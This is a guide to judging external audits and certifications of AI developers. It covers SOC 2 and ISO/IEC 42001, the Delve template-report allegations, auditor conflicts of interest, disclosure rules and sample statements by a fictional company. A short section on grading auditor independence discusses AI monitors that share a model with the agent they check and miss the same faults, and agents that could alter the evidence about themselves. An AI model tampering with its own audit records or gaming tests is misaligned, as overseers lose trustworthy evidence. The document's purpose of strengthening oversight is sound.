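In a SOC 2 report, the buyer should start with the accountant's opinion, then read the test results for the controls that protect the buyer's own data. The buyer should also check what the report excludes, such as a cloud host whose controls the accountant didn't examine. The check fails if the opinion is qualified and the company never mentioned it, or if an important control failed and the company doesn't explain how it responded.

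A report without exceptions isn't suspicious in itself, but it should be clear what the accountant did to look for them. The Journal of Accountancy article warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on inquiry, which means taking the client's word. If the accountant checked whether former employees lose their access only by asking a manager, the result is very weak evidence that they do.

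According to Captain Compliance, every leaked Type II report stated that the company had had no security incidents, staff changes or departing customers during the period. Even if each of the 259 companies had a 99% chance of having no staff changes, the chance that all of them had none would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. At 80%, which is more realistic for growing start-ups, it would be practically zero. If Captain Compliance is right about the reports, many of these statements must have been false.

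A buyer with only one report couldn't do this calculation, but could check the report against the supplier's own announcements. If the supplier announced a new head of engineering in May, a statement in the report that there were no staff changes between January and June is wrong.

Large companies can also compare reports from different suppliers. In a Journal of Accountancy article published shortly before DeepDelver's accusations, Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that some reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the firms that O'Brien criticises, but anyone with a few reports can test the claim.

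The assessor may also have lacked the access to do the job properly. Kim and colleagues give the AI system one of four overall grades, and the lowest is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This grade is useful because an assessor who must choose between pass and fail may be tempted to pass whatever it couldn't examine. For other attestations, the buyer can ask what access the assessor requested and didn't get.

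### Check the period, version and expiry date

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is still useful if the period it covers ended last month, but if the period ended 14 months ago, the buyer should ask why there isn't a newer report. Companies sometimes cover the time since the period ended with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but management writes the letter and the accountant doesn't check it. With an ISO certificate, the buyer should ask the certifier whether it is still valid, because a copy looks the same after the certificate is suspended. For an AI system, the buyer should also compare the model version in the report with the one now in use.

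The start of the period can also show that a report is unreliable, since a company founded in May can't have a report on how its controls worked from January. Delve promised results in days. That may be possible for a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls, but not for a Type 2 report unless the controls have already been running for months.

IANS reports an allegation that Delve's system generated conclusions before the periods under review had ended. The date on the final report wouldn't reveal this, because the auditor could sign an early draft after the period ended. A buyer would have to ask when the auditor carried out the tests, and perhaps ask to see a dated example.

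### Look for conflicts of interest

To judge how independent an assessor is, a buyer needs to know who pays for the assessment, who chooses its scope, who decides what to publish, and whether the assessor helped design the controls.

The company being assessed usually pays the assessor, who may want to keep it as a client. If an audit firm gets half of its clients from one software vendor, it risks losing much of its business by failing them. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, while Delve says clients are free to choose. Both could be true, since a busy start-up will probably accept the auditor it is offered.

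The company usually chooses the scope as well, so even a strict, honest assessor can write an accurate report that covers only the safest part of the business.

A developer that controls what gets published can mislead people even when every assessor is independent. It could commission four assessments and publish only the most favourable. Using unpaid assessors doesn't solve this problem. METR takes no payment, but it still needed companies' approval to publish their non-public evidence.

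An assessor that designed the controls is judging its own work. The case against Delve is an extreme version of this. If Delve supplied the evidence and also wrote the auditors' conclusions, there was no independent examination. IANS suggests that companies ask the software vendor what the auditor can access, and at what stage. If the auditor receives a draft with the results already filled in, the attestation fails this check.

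Promises about the result are another warning sign. DeepDelver was told that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. The Journal of Accountancy article notes that people could question an accountant's independence if the platform that refers clients to the accountant promises those clients favourable outcomes.

A very low price can also be a warning. DeepDelver says that Delve's offer for SOC 2 fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. That would pay the testers at most $30 an hour, even if nothing else in the offer cost anything. A company's customers don't usually know what it paid, but they can ask who did the penetration test and request the report.

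Audit software can collect records directly from a client's systems, which saves time and is probably more reliable than asking employees for screenshots. Vendors also argue that it makes SOC 2 affordable for more companies. The conflict arises when the vendor also influences the auditor's judgement.

### Independence in the White House accord

Six AI companies agreed in the White House accord to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their controls, but the accord leaves most of these questions open. Desai criticises it for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

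Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits, and both could announce that an independent auditor had assessed their safety controls. One might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to look at only a few of them. The other might hire a firm with no earlier ties, give it wide access and let it publish whatever it finds.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it more work and keep out some competitors. Anyone can check the criticism against the accord's text, so this interest matters more in judging the remedies.

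### Proposed remedies and their problems

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest, published methods, and accreditation "where appropriate". Accreditation would give buyers a register to check and help keep out firms that know nothing about AI. But the client would still choose and pay the assessor. Delve also describes the auditors in its network as accredited, so buyers would have to find out who had accredited a firm and for what. As the UK government found in 2025, AI assurance services may still be too varied for one set of requirements.

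A second proposal is to oversee the auditors. Desai calls for independent quality reviews, and the AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating firms a badge. A badge could help buyers, but careless firms might not take part, and the AICPA would be judging its own members. Existing peer reviews also have accountants check other accountants. If these reviews happen every three years and cover only a sample, a firm could sign thousands of reports before anyone noticed a problem. A government inspector would be more independent of the profession, but it would need to hire people who understand AI, and it might face political pressure.

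Other proposals would change how assessors are paid. Developers could contribute to a common fund, or a regulator could appoint the assessor and charge the developer. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding. Any of these arrangements would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient assessor with more work. But if the largest contributors to a common fund choose its managers, they could still influence who gets the work. The assessor would still depend on the developer for access to its models and staff.

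All of these remedies cost money, and Desai warns that smaller developers may not be able to afford them. A small company that uses AI to sort invoices needs less scrutiny than one that trains a model capable of breaking into networks. It seems sensible to start with the cheapest remedy, which is to make every assessor disclose who paid, who set the scope, who could edit the report, and what other work it does for the client. Readers can then take any conflict of interest into account, though disclosure doesn't remove it.

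### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, instead of the usual yes or no. The scheme is for audits of AI agents, including those in which a second AI does some of the checking. The scales cover who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor's AI shares with the agent (its "substrate"), and how easily someone could have altered the evidence.

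| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the two AIs share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only by inventing records at the start |
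| 3 | A regulator or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's own model and trusts the agent's account of what it did, the audit gets a 0.

The scale for shared technology is the least familiar. Two AIs built on the same model tend to miss the same things, so agreement between them may mean little. Suppose each misses a fault with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

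Chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and the misses are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), both AIs miss the fault 1% of the time. If *ρ* = 1, both miss it 10% of the time, so the second AI adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes were worth only about two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, which would put the chance of both missing the fault at about 5%. Those judges were rating text, not auditing agents, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that using another company's model helps less than one might hope.

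Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault that the agent had missed, using the type of fault each audit handles worst. The rate is 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family, and 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records. The researchers calculated these rates from values they chose, and nobody has measured the rates on real audits. The calculation is still a good reason to think that an outside firm isn't always the better choice if its AI misses the same faults as the agent.

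Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can rank an audit above a slightly stronger one. The internal team in this example gets a 1 overall because it belongs to the company. An audit with a 2 on every scale gets a 2 overall, even though its worst result under the same assumptions is 45.8%, slightly below the internal team's. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem and want auditors to publish all three grades.

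The evidence scale also does not measure whether a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a collection of web records in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A digital signature on one of these records could be valid even though the end of the page was missing. They therefore want auditors to state whether each important record is complete, what it was drawn from and what they left out.

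The scheme would be most useful for AI agents that check other AI agents, but the question about evidence also applies to the Delve case. According to DeepDelver, most of Delve's "integrations" with other software were forms for uploading screenshots. A client could easily edit a screenshot, or take it on the one day when the setting was right. Even an honest auditor with no ties to Delve would have weak evidence if they relied on those screenshots.

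## Why a developer may have no external attestation

The checks in the previous section require a document, and many AI developers have none to show. The reason may be ordinary, such as that the company is new, or worrying, such as a failed audit. A buyer can usually narrow it down by asking the developer for a specific reason and comparing the answer with facts such as the company's size, its products and the number of assessors who offer such audits or certifications.

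### No scheme, or no legal duty

Some claims can't be certified because there is no agreed standard for them. For example, a developer that says its model never deceives users would struggle to find an assessor to confirm it, because people in the field haven't agreed on what would count as proof. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI systems. In September, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The UK government warns that certifying assurance methods too early could imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

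A developer may say it has no attestation because there is no standard for AI safety. A reader can test this reason by writing down the exact claim to be attested and looking for another company with an attestation for it. The reason may explain why the developer has no certificate for its model's behaviour, but not why it has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since several of its competitors have one.

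A developer may have no external assessment because the law does not require one yet (Illinois's audits start in 2028) or because the developer is below the legal thresholds. A reader can check this against the company's revenue and the uses it advertises. This is rarely the whole reason, since the developer could have sought an assessment voluntarily.

Sometimes the law requires an assessment before the assessors are ready. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects bottlenecks under the AI Act. It doubts that governments can designate enough bodies, and that those bodies can assess devices with AI, before the Act's rules apply to those devices. Its members know the workload, but they would also benefit from easier designation. If a manufacturer gives this reason, a buyer can check the European Commission's list for a body designated for that kind of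 device.

### Companies too new to have a record

A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers controls over a period, so a new company can't get one until that period ends. The accountant then needs time to write it. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, which presents a 2024 benchmark study, gives an average of 69.9 days between the end of the period and the report.

Suppose a start-up's controls begin working on 1 January and the examination covers the six months to 30 June. With an average delay, the report arrives around 8 September. A customer who asks for the report in May can't get it, however careful the company is. The start-up could offer a Type 1 report in the meantime.

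Being new is a weaker excuse for having no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because a company may be able to get one before it is fully operational. The company's founding and product launch dates are usually public. Being small mainly affects whether it can spare the money and staff for certification.

### What certification costs

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management, ties the length of an audit to the number of people whose work affects the AI management system. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* lists the auditor days, some of which appear here:

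| People in scope | Company that produces AI | Company that only uses AI | Company with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

The headcount includes contractors and support staff such as the security team, and part-time work counts in proportion. A bank with 10,000 employees could have a short audit if only 30 of them work on AI. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, starts from the headcount and adjusts the audit time for complex systems, high-risk uses and regulated sectors.

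Later audits are shorter. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, each yearly surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first one. For an AI producer with 150 people in scope, at an invented rate of $2,500 a day, the three-year cycle would cost:

First audit: 13 days

Two surveillance audits: 2 × 13/3 ≈ 8.7 days

Total: 21.7 days × $2,500 ≈ $54,000, or about $18,000 a year

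Estimates of the full cost vary widely. AuditXYZ's *Cheapest Way to Get ISO 42001 Certified (2026)* (2026) puts it at $12,000 to $90,000, including $12,000 to $30,000 for the audit. Elevate's *ISO 42001 Certification vs Compliance* puts it at $85,000 for small teams and up to $650,000 for large enterprises. Neither estimate is official, and they probably count different things. Judging by the number of auditor days, most of a very large bill probably goes on preparation, such as consultants, software and the company's own staff, unless the company has far more than 175 people in scope.

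Public figures for SOC 2 are no better. *A-LIGN*, Korpak's page on that firm in a directory of auditors, lists its Type 2 examinations at $15,000 to $50,000, taking three to twelve months. This price range covers only one firm and doesn't come from the firm itself.

A survey by A-LIGN, cited by Sneider (2026) in *AI and Compliance Automation*, gives a rough idea of what companies spend on audits. In it, 42% of companies with 100 to 1,000 employees spent $100,000 to $200,000 a year on all their audits combined. Sneider also reports, from software vendors' data, that gathering the evidence for one assessment by hand takes 20 to 40 hours.

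A-LIGN (2026) surveyed 1,043 people, mostly at American companies, and found that 97% of organisations go through at least two audits a year. A quarter called managing several audits their greatest compliance challenge, and 20% named limited staffing as a key barrier. These results show that audits are a burden for companies that have them, but they are much weaker evidence of how many companies gave up on getting audited, because nearly everyone in the survey was already being audited.

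There is some evidence that cost puts companies off certification. The UK government cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost.

A buyer can test a claim that an audit costs too much by comparing the price with the developer's resources. A four-person company funded by grants may be unable to afford an audit. A developer that has just raised $50 million can afford one, so if it cites cost, it probably had other priorities. It should at least be able to show a price quote from an auditor.

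### Whether there are enough assessors

The shortage of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 has eased. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to accreditation in Britain and 12 more in a second group. BSI (2026) announced in March that the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited it, and ControlCase (2026) gained American accreditation in August. A developer that couldn't find an accredited certifier in early 2025 had a good reason for not being certified, but by December 2026 it should be able to say which certifiers it approached and when they could start.

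Rules on independence and insurance can still limit a developer's choice of certifier. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces both. If a client took management system advice from a firm with ties to the certifier, the accepted remedy is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. The certifier also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, so a small certifier might have to turn down a very large developer.

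Qualified people are harder to find than accredited firms. The UK government estimated in 2024 that the country had 161 home-grown AI assurance firms, and these firms, especially the smaller ones, struggled to hire and keep people with the right skills. A UK consortium is now working on a code of ethics and a skills framework, which techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes as building blocks for a future professional certification. In August, PECB (2026) became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify individuals who audit AI management systems.

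The shortage is probably worst for audits of frontier developers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues point out that many people with this expertise own shares in the companies they would audit. They add that auditors have much less money than developers and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. A frontier developer can therefore reasonably say that it is hard to find an auditor for the whole company, but not that nobody could examine its data security.

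### Fear of exposing secrets

An outside tester can create security risks. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds, of which the most obvious is theft of the model. Others include using the model's answers to reconstruct its capabilities, stealing a tester's login, and leaving access open after the evaluation ends. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

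Whether fear of theft explains a missing attestation depends on the type of assessment. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 without seeing its source code. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant can check who is able to copy the model's weights without receiving a copy. Fear of theft is a better reason to refuse an evaluator who wants to study the model's internal workings.

Even then, the developer doesn't have to refuse outright. It can let a few people read documents on its premises, or use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where evaluators can run tests without taking a copy of the model. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one. A reader can ask what access the assessor requested and what the developer offered instead.

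The UK government found that some companies may not keep information about their AI systems in a form that an assessor could use. A developer in this position might prefer to cite trade secrets, which are a more flattering explanation for having no attestation.

### Models that people download

SOC 2 suits companies that run a service for others, such as cloud hosts and payroll processors. If a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles patients' data. The hospital decides who can log in, how long to keep records and when to install updates, so a SOC 2 report on the developer wouldn't cover how the hospital handles the data or manages the system.

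A developer that only publishes models can reasonably have no SOC 2 report. This is less reasonable if it also sells access to a hosted version, and its price list will usually show whether it does. Even without a hosted service, an assessor could examine how the developer trained the model, whether it protects the published files from tampering, and how it manages its AI work. The developer can also seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

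### Assessments that are unfinished, lapsed or unsuccessful

A developer without an attestation may say that its audit is in progress, which is easy to claim and often true. In the 2024 study of SOC reports, 15% of reports were issued more than 100 days after the audit period ended, and a year earlier one report had taken 535 days. A buyer can ask for the assessor's name, the end date of the audit period and the expected date of the report. If the expected date has moved twice, the buyer should ask what the assessor found.

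The certifier can confirm whether an ISO certificate has lapsed or been suspended. Certificates may lapse for ordinary reasons, such as a merger or a change of certifier, and the developer should be able to produce the old certificate and explain what happened.

Bad results are much harder to discover than good ones, because a refused certification leaves no certificate to look up and a developer can withhold an adverse SOC 2 report. The developer may also have stopped the audit when it expected a bad result.

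The best test is probably to ask the developer directly and get the answer in writing: "In the past three years, has any assessor refused to certify you, withdrawn from the work, or given a qualified or adverse opinion?" A developer takes a greater legal risk by lying in a contract than by omitting something from its website. A "yes" needn't disqualify the developer, since the problem may have been small and the developer may have fixed it.

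### Developers that don't want scrutiny

A developer may also avoid assessment because it expects an embarrassing finding or doesn't want the delay. Brundage and colleagues note that some companies may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Outsiders can't observe these motives directly, but they can see whether the developer refuses cheap and harmless forms of scrutiny as well as expensive ones.

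Rules against misuse in a developer's terms of service can lead honest researchers to do less testing than they would like, because they fear losing their accounts. A developer that welcomes scrutiny can explicitly permit good-faith testing and promise not to retaliate, which takes almost no money or effort.

Some developers may object to a particular scheme on principle. They might think that ISO/IEC 42001 rewards paperwork, or share the concerns that accountants raised in the Journal of Accountancy about template SOC 2 reports. A developer with such an objection should offer better evidence, such as detailed test results, because without it the objection looks more like an excuse.

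### Three developers with different gaps

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in 2024 covers four named services, so customers of its other services can't rely on that announcement. AWS can clearly afford audits and is willing to have them, so it probably chose to certify those four services first. Customers can check whether the current certificate covers more.

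A developer's security certificate may not cover its downloadable models. OpenAI's notice about its information security certificate, for example, names only hosted products, which leaves out gpt-oss models that a business runs on its own machines. OpenAI did have outsiders review its safety work before it released those models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the promising early examples of third-party assessment. A developer can therefore seek outside scrutiny of a downloadable model even when the usual certificates don't apply.

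Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a developer that doesn't prioritise outside use of its systems. A company like this has few customers who might ask for a SOC 2 report, and it is unlikely to have enough revenue to come under the Illinois law. Commercial pressure and the law may therefore not lead it to get an audit, and the lack of one would reveal little about how careful the company is. It could still lose its weights to a thief or run a dangerous model internally.

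### The argument that silence means bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Suppose, for example, that five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this.

Suppose five developers have scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each has the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 gain by proving their scores, so they do. The average of the other three is now 40, so the developer with 60 discloses too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 also discloses. Only the developer with the lowest score is still silent, and buyers correctly assume that its score is 20.

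In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that this reasoning fails if disclosure is costly. Suppose proving a score costs the equivalent of 25 points. The developer with 80 still discloses, because it is left with 55, while silence would put it in a group with an average of 50. The developer with 60 would be left with only 35, less than the average of 40 among the three silent developers, so it stays silent and buyers underrate it. For an AI developer, the cost includes the fee, staff time and the risk to its secrets.

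Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but there are five more developers that would have the same range of scores and have never been assessed, so they can't prove anything. The assessed developers with 60, 80 and 100 still disclose, but those with 20 and 40 can now stay silent because buyers can't tell them from the five without results. The average score of the seven silent developers is about 51, so buyers can't assume that silence means a very low score.

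Dye's point applies strongly to new schemes. Few companies have had an audit of their whole approach to AI safety, so a developer without one is in a large and mixed group. Having no SOC 2 report, and not explaining why, looks worse if nearly every established competitor has one and customers keep asking for it. In A-LIGN's survey, 80% of companies that use AI said customers already ask about their risk management, so many developers must know that buyers notice.

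Probability makes the difference clearer. Suppose a buyer thinks at first that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Let *a* be the share of careful developers that get an attestation and *b* the share of careless ones:

Chance that a developer with no attestation is careful = (1 − *a*) / [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)]

If 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones get attested, this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70), or 22%. If the rates are only 10% and 5%, it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 49%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing. The table adds a third invented case, in which careless developers can get an attestation nearly as easily as careful ones:

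| Careful developers attested | Careless developers attested | Chance of being careful, with an attestation | Chance of being careful, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| 80% | 75% | 52% | 44% |

In the second case, having an attestation is a good sign, but lacking one means little. In the third, neither means much. SOC 2 could end up in the third case if template reports became common.

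The conclusion also depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. With the rates in the first row, a buyer who had good reason to think a developer 90% likely to be careful would still put the chance at 72% after finding no attestation.

A buyer can't find the true rates of attestation on a website, but can estimate them by counting how many of ten similar companies have one. The buyer can also ask why this developer doesn't. A reason that checks out, such as a launch date two months ago, puts the developer in a group where even careful companies rarely have an attestation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses them access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields. A buyer could treat a refusal to explain a missing attestation in much the same way.

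### What a developer can offer instead

Published test methods are a good start, especially if the developer writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before it runs the tests, so that it can't choose the measure that makes the model look best. If it also publishes the test material and keeps the same model version available, outsiders can repeat the tests. A successful repetition by a university would be independent evidence, although not an attestation. But developers may later train models on published tests, which makes the scores less meaningful.

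A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It attracts people with unusual ideas and can run all year. But the number of reports is hard to interpret, since ten reports could mean the system has few flaws or the rewards are too low.

Two separate teams can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 10 in common (invented figures). The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws:

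Estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Flaws found by at least one team = 20 + 15 − 10 = 25

About five would remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, which is likely with AI models.

Internal auditors can see far more than bounty hunters, including unreleased models and the records of safety decisions, and they can return every week. But they work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Their reports are more useful if they go straight to the board and include the problems the auditors found.

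Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But it might go easy on a competitor that will soon test its models in return.

Published tests and bounties don't cover what the developer keeps private. An outsider could reproduce every published result and still not know that the company uses a riskier model internally, or that its head of safety objected to the last release. Outsiders can find such things out only if they can choose which records to open and which employees to question.

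## How to state in documentation that there is no external attestation

Published tests, bug bounties and internal audits can make up for some of the missing outside scrutiny, but readers still need to know that no independent party has attested to the result. The clearest way to tell them is a short statement in the documentation where a badge would go. Rules already require some of the largest developers to disclose something similar, and smaller developers can borrow from those rules.

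### What US states require of the largest developers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as in the Illinois law. A frontier developer with less revenue publishes a shorter report, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and languages, and doesn't have to mention third-party evaluators.

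The law doesn't define "extent", but a developer that used no outside evaluators seems to have to disclose that too. Levi and colleagues describe the matching clause in Illinois as covering the extent of "any involvement", so the extent can be zero. The developer can redact trade secrets, as in Illinois, but it is hard to see how the absence of outside evaluators could be one.

A vague answer is a bigger risk. A company could write that it "worked with leading external experts throughout development" and argue that this is a summary. The clause doesn't expressly require the company to name the evaluators or say which version they tested, how long they had or what they found, though a reader would learn much more from these details. The clause is also in a list about catastrophic risk, so the answer may leave out certificates and security reports.

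Readers can check a transparency report against the developer's published framework, which must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If the developer promises outside tests of every major model in the framework but mentions none in the report, it should explain the discrepancy.

The Illinois General Assembly copied California's clause and added that the summaries must be machine-readable, to make it easier to verify claims about models. The clause has no start date of its own, so it should apply from January 2027, when the Act takes effect, although the framework doesn't become compulsory until 2028.

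New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, includes the same duty to summarise third-party involvement, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the New York and California transparency reports as identical. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most companies that sell AI products therefore have no duty to summarise third-party involvement.

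The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would go further than the transparency reports by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary. From 2029, the company could hire only state-accredited verifiers.

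### What the EU code requires when there is no outside evaluator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. "Independent external" means the evaluator doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A consultant who earns most of their income from the developer probably wouldn't qualify. The company must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and can't store or analyse what happens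 in their test runs without their permission.

Under one of two exceptions, the company can do without an outside evaluator if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, which may never have had an outside test. The company must know such a model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

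The other exception is for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, so a company that allows 20 for the call and then 20 for the evaluation should start at least eight weeks before release.

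A company that used no outside evaluator must show in its Model Report how it met the conditions of one of the exceptions. If it did use an outside evaluator, it must explain its choice of evaluator and include any available report from them, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluator keeps control over publishing its own findings.

The full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and doesn't have to publish one for a "similarly safe or safer" model. So the public may never see why a model had no outside evaluation, but the AI Office can press for a better answer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

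| Rules | Who has to disclose | What they disclose about outside evaluators | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers | The extent of their involvement | The public |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The extent of their involvement | The public |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The extent of their involvement, in machine-readable form | The public |
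| EU code | Signatories with the most advanced models | Reports and the reason for choosing the evaluator, or a justification for having none | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |

The second exception in the EU code is a good model for a small developer, even though the code doesn't apply to it. "We couldn't find an assessor" is much more believable if the developer gives the dates of its search, and more useful if the developer also says that its conclusions are less certain without one.

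### The parts of the statement

A developer with no external attestations should list the documents buyers usually ask for and say that it has none of them, giving a date and a version. Buyers want to know about particular things, so a general statement like "We have no external attestations" is hard to use. The list should treat the company, the product and the model separately, since a later certificate may cover only one of them. The developer should also disclose any refused certificate or adverse opinion, because leaving it out would make "not certified" sound like "not yet assessed".

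The statement should say what the developer assessed itself and who did the work, including whether the people who marked the answers had helped to build the model. It should also give the number of tests as well as the result. If a model gets 31 of 500 answers wrong, the error rate is 6.2%, and the true rate for questions of that kind probably lies between 4% and 9%. If it gets 3 of 50 wrong, the error rate is about the same (6%), but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

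A developer may have had outside work done that falls short of an attestation, such as a penetration test, a university's experiment or a customer's own review. For this work, the developer should name the tester, the version tested, the dates, the kind of access and what the test left out. It should also disclose who paid and who decided what to publish.

One or two sentences are enough to explain why there is no external attestation, provided a reader can check them. For example, "We launched in September" is easy to check, but "We take a different approach to assurance" doesn't give a reason.

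A developer that plans to be audited can promise to have the audit but not to pass it, because the auditor decides the result. "Certification expected in March" treats that result as a matter of scheduling. The documentation could instead say, "The audit starts on 18 January, and the certifier may refuse a certificate." A developer with no plan should say that it has none, because "we are exploring certification" could stay on a website for years without an audit taking place.

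To say who will update the statement and when, a developer needs to give only a job title, a date, and the events that would prompt an earlier update, such as a new version or the end of an audit. The most valuable promise is to report an audit's outcome whether the developer passes or fails. Without it, a developer that fails can quietly delete the sentence about the audit.

### Three statements for one small developer

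Quillmoor is a fictional company with 12 employees. Housing associations use its product, Quillmoor Reply, to draft answers to tenants' questions. The company adapts a publicly downloadable model and runs it on rented servers.

In the first case, nobody outside the company has assessed anything:

> As of 1 December 2026, no outside body has certified, audited or tested our company, Quillmoor Reply 2.3 or the model behind it. We have no ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and no SOC 2 report, and no assessor has refused to give us any of these. Our cloud host has its own SOC 2 report, which does not cover our software or staff. We began selling the product in September 2026 and do not yet have the records for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. We have not planned an external assessment. In November 2026, two of our engineers, one of whom had helped to build the product, put 500 questions from tenants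 to version 2.3 and compared the answers with the landlords' published policies. They judged 31 answers (6.2%) to be wrong. We have not tested questions in languages other than English. Our head of engineering will update this statement with each new version, and by 1 June 2027 at the latest.

It would be misleading to write "Quillmoor Reply runs on fully audited infrastructure." That is true of the host's data centre, but a housing association would probably take the host's audit to cover what Quillmoor's staff do with tenants' messages.

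Quillmoor could also leave out any mention of attestation and fill the page with details of its encryption. That wouldn't be a lie, but the buyer would have to guess whether Quillmoor had failed an audit, never had one or forgotten to mention it. Its salespeople would also have to improvise an answer when somebody asked.

In the second case, Quillmoor is in the middle of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit:

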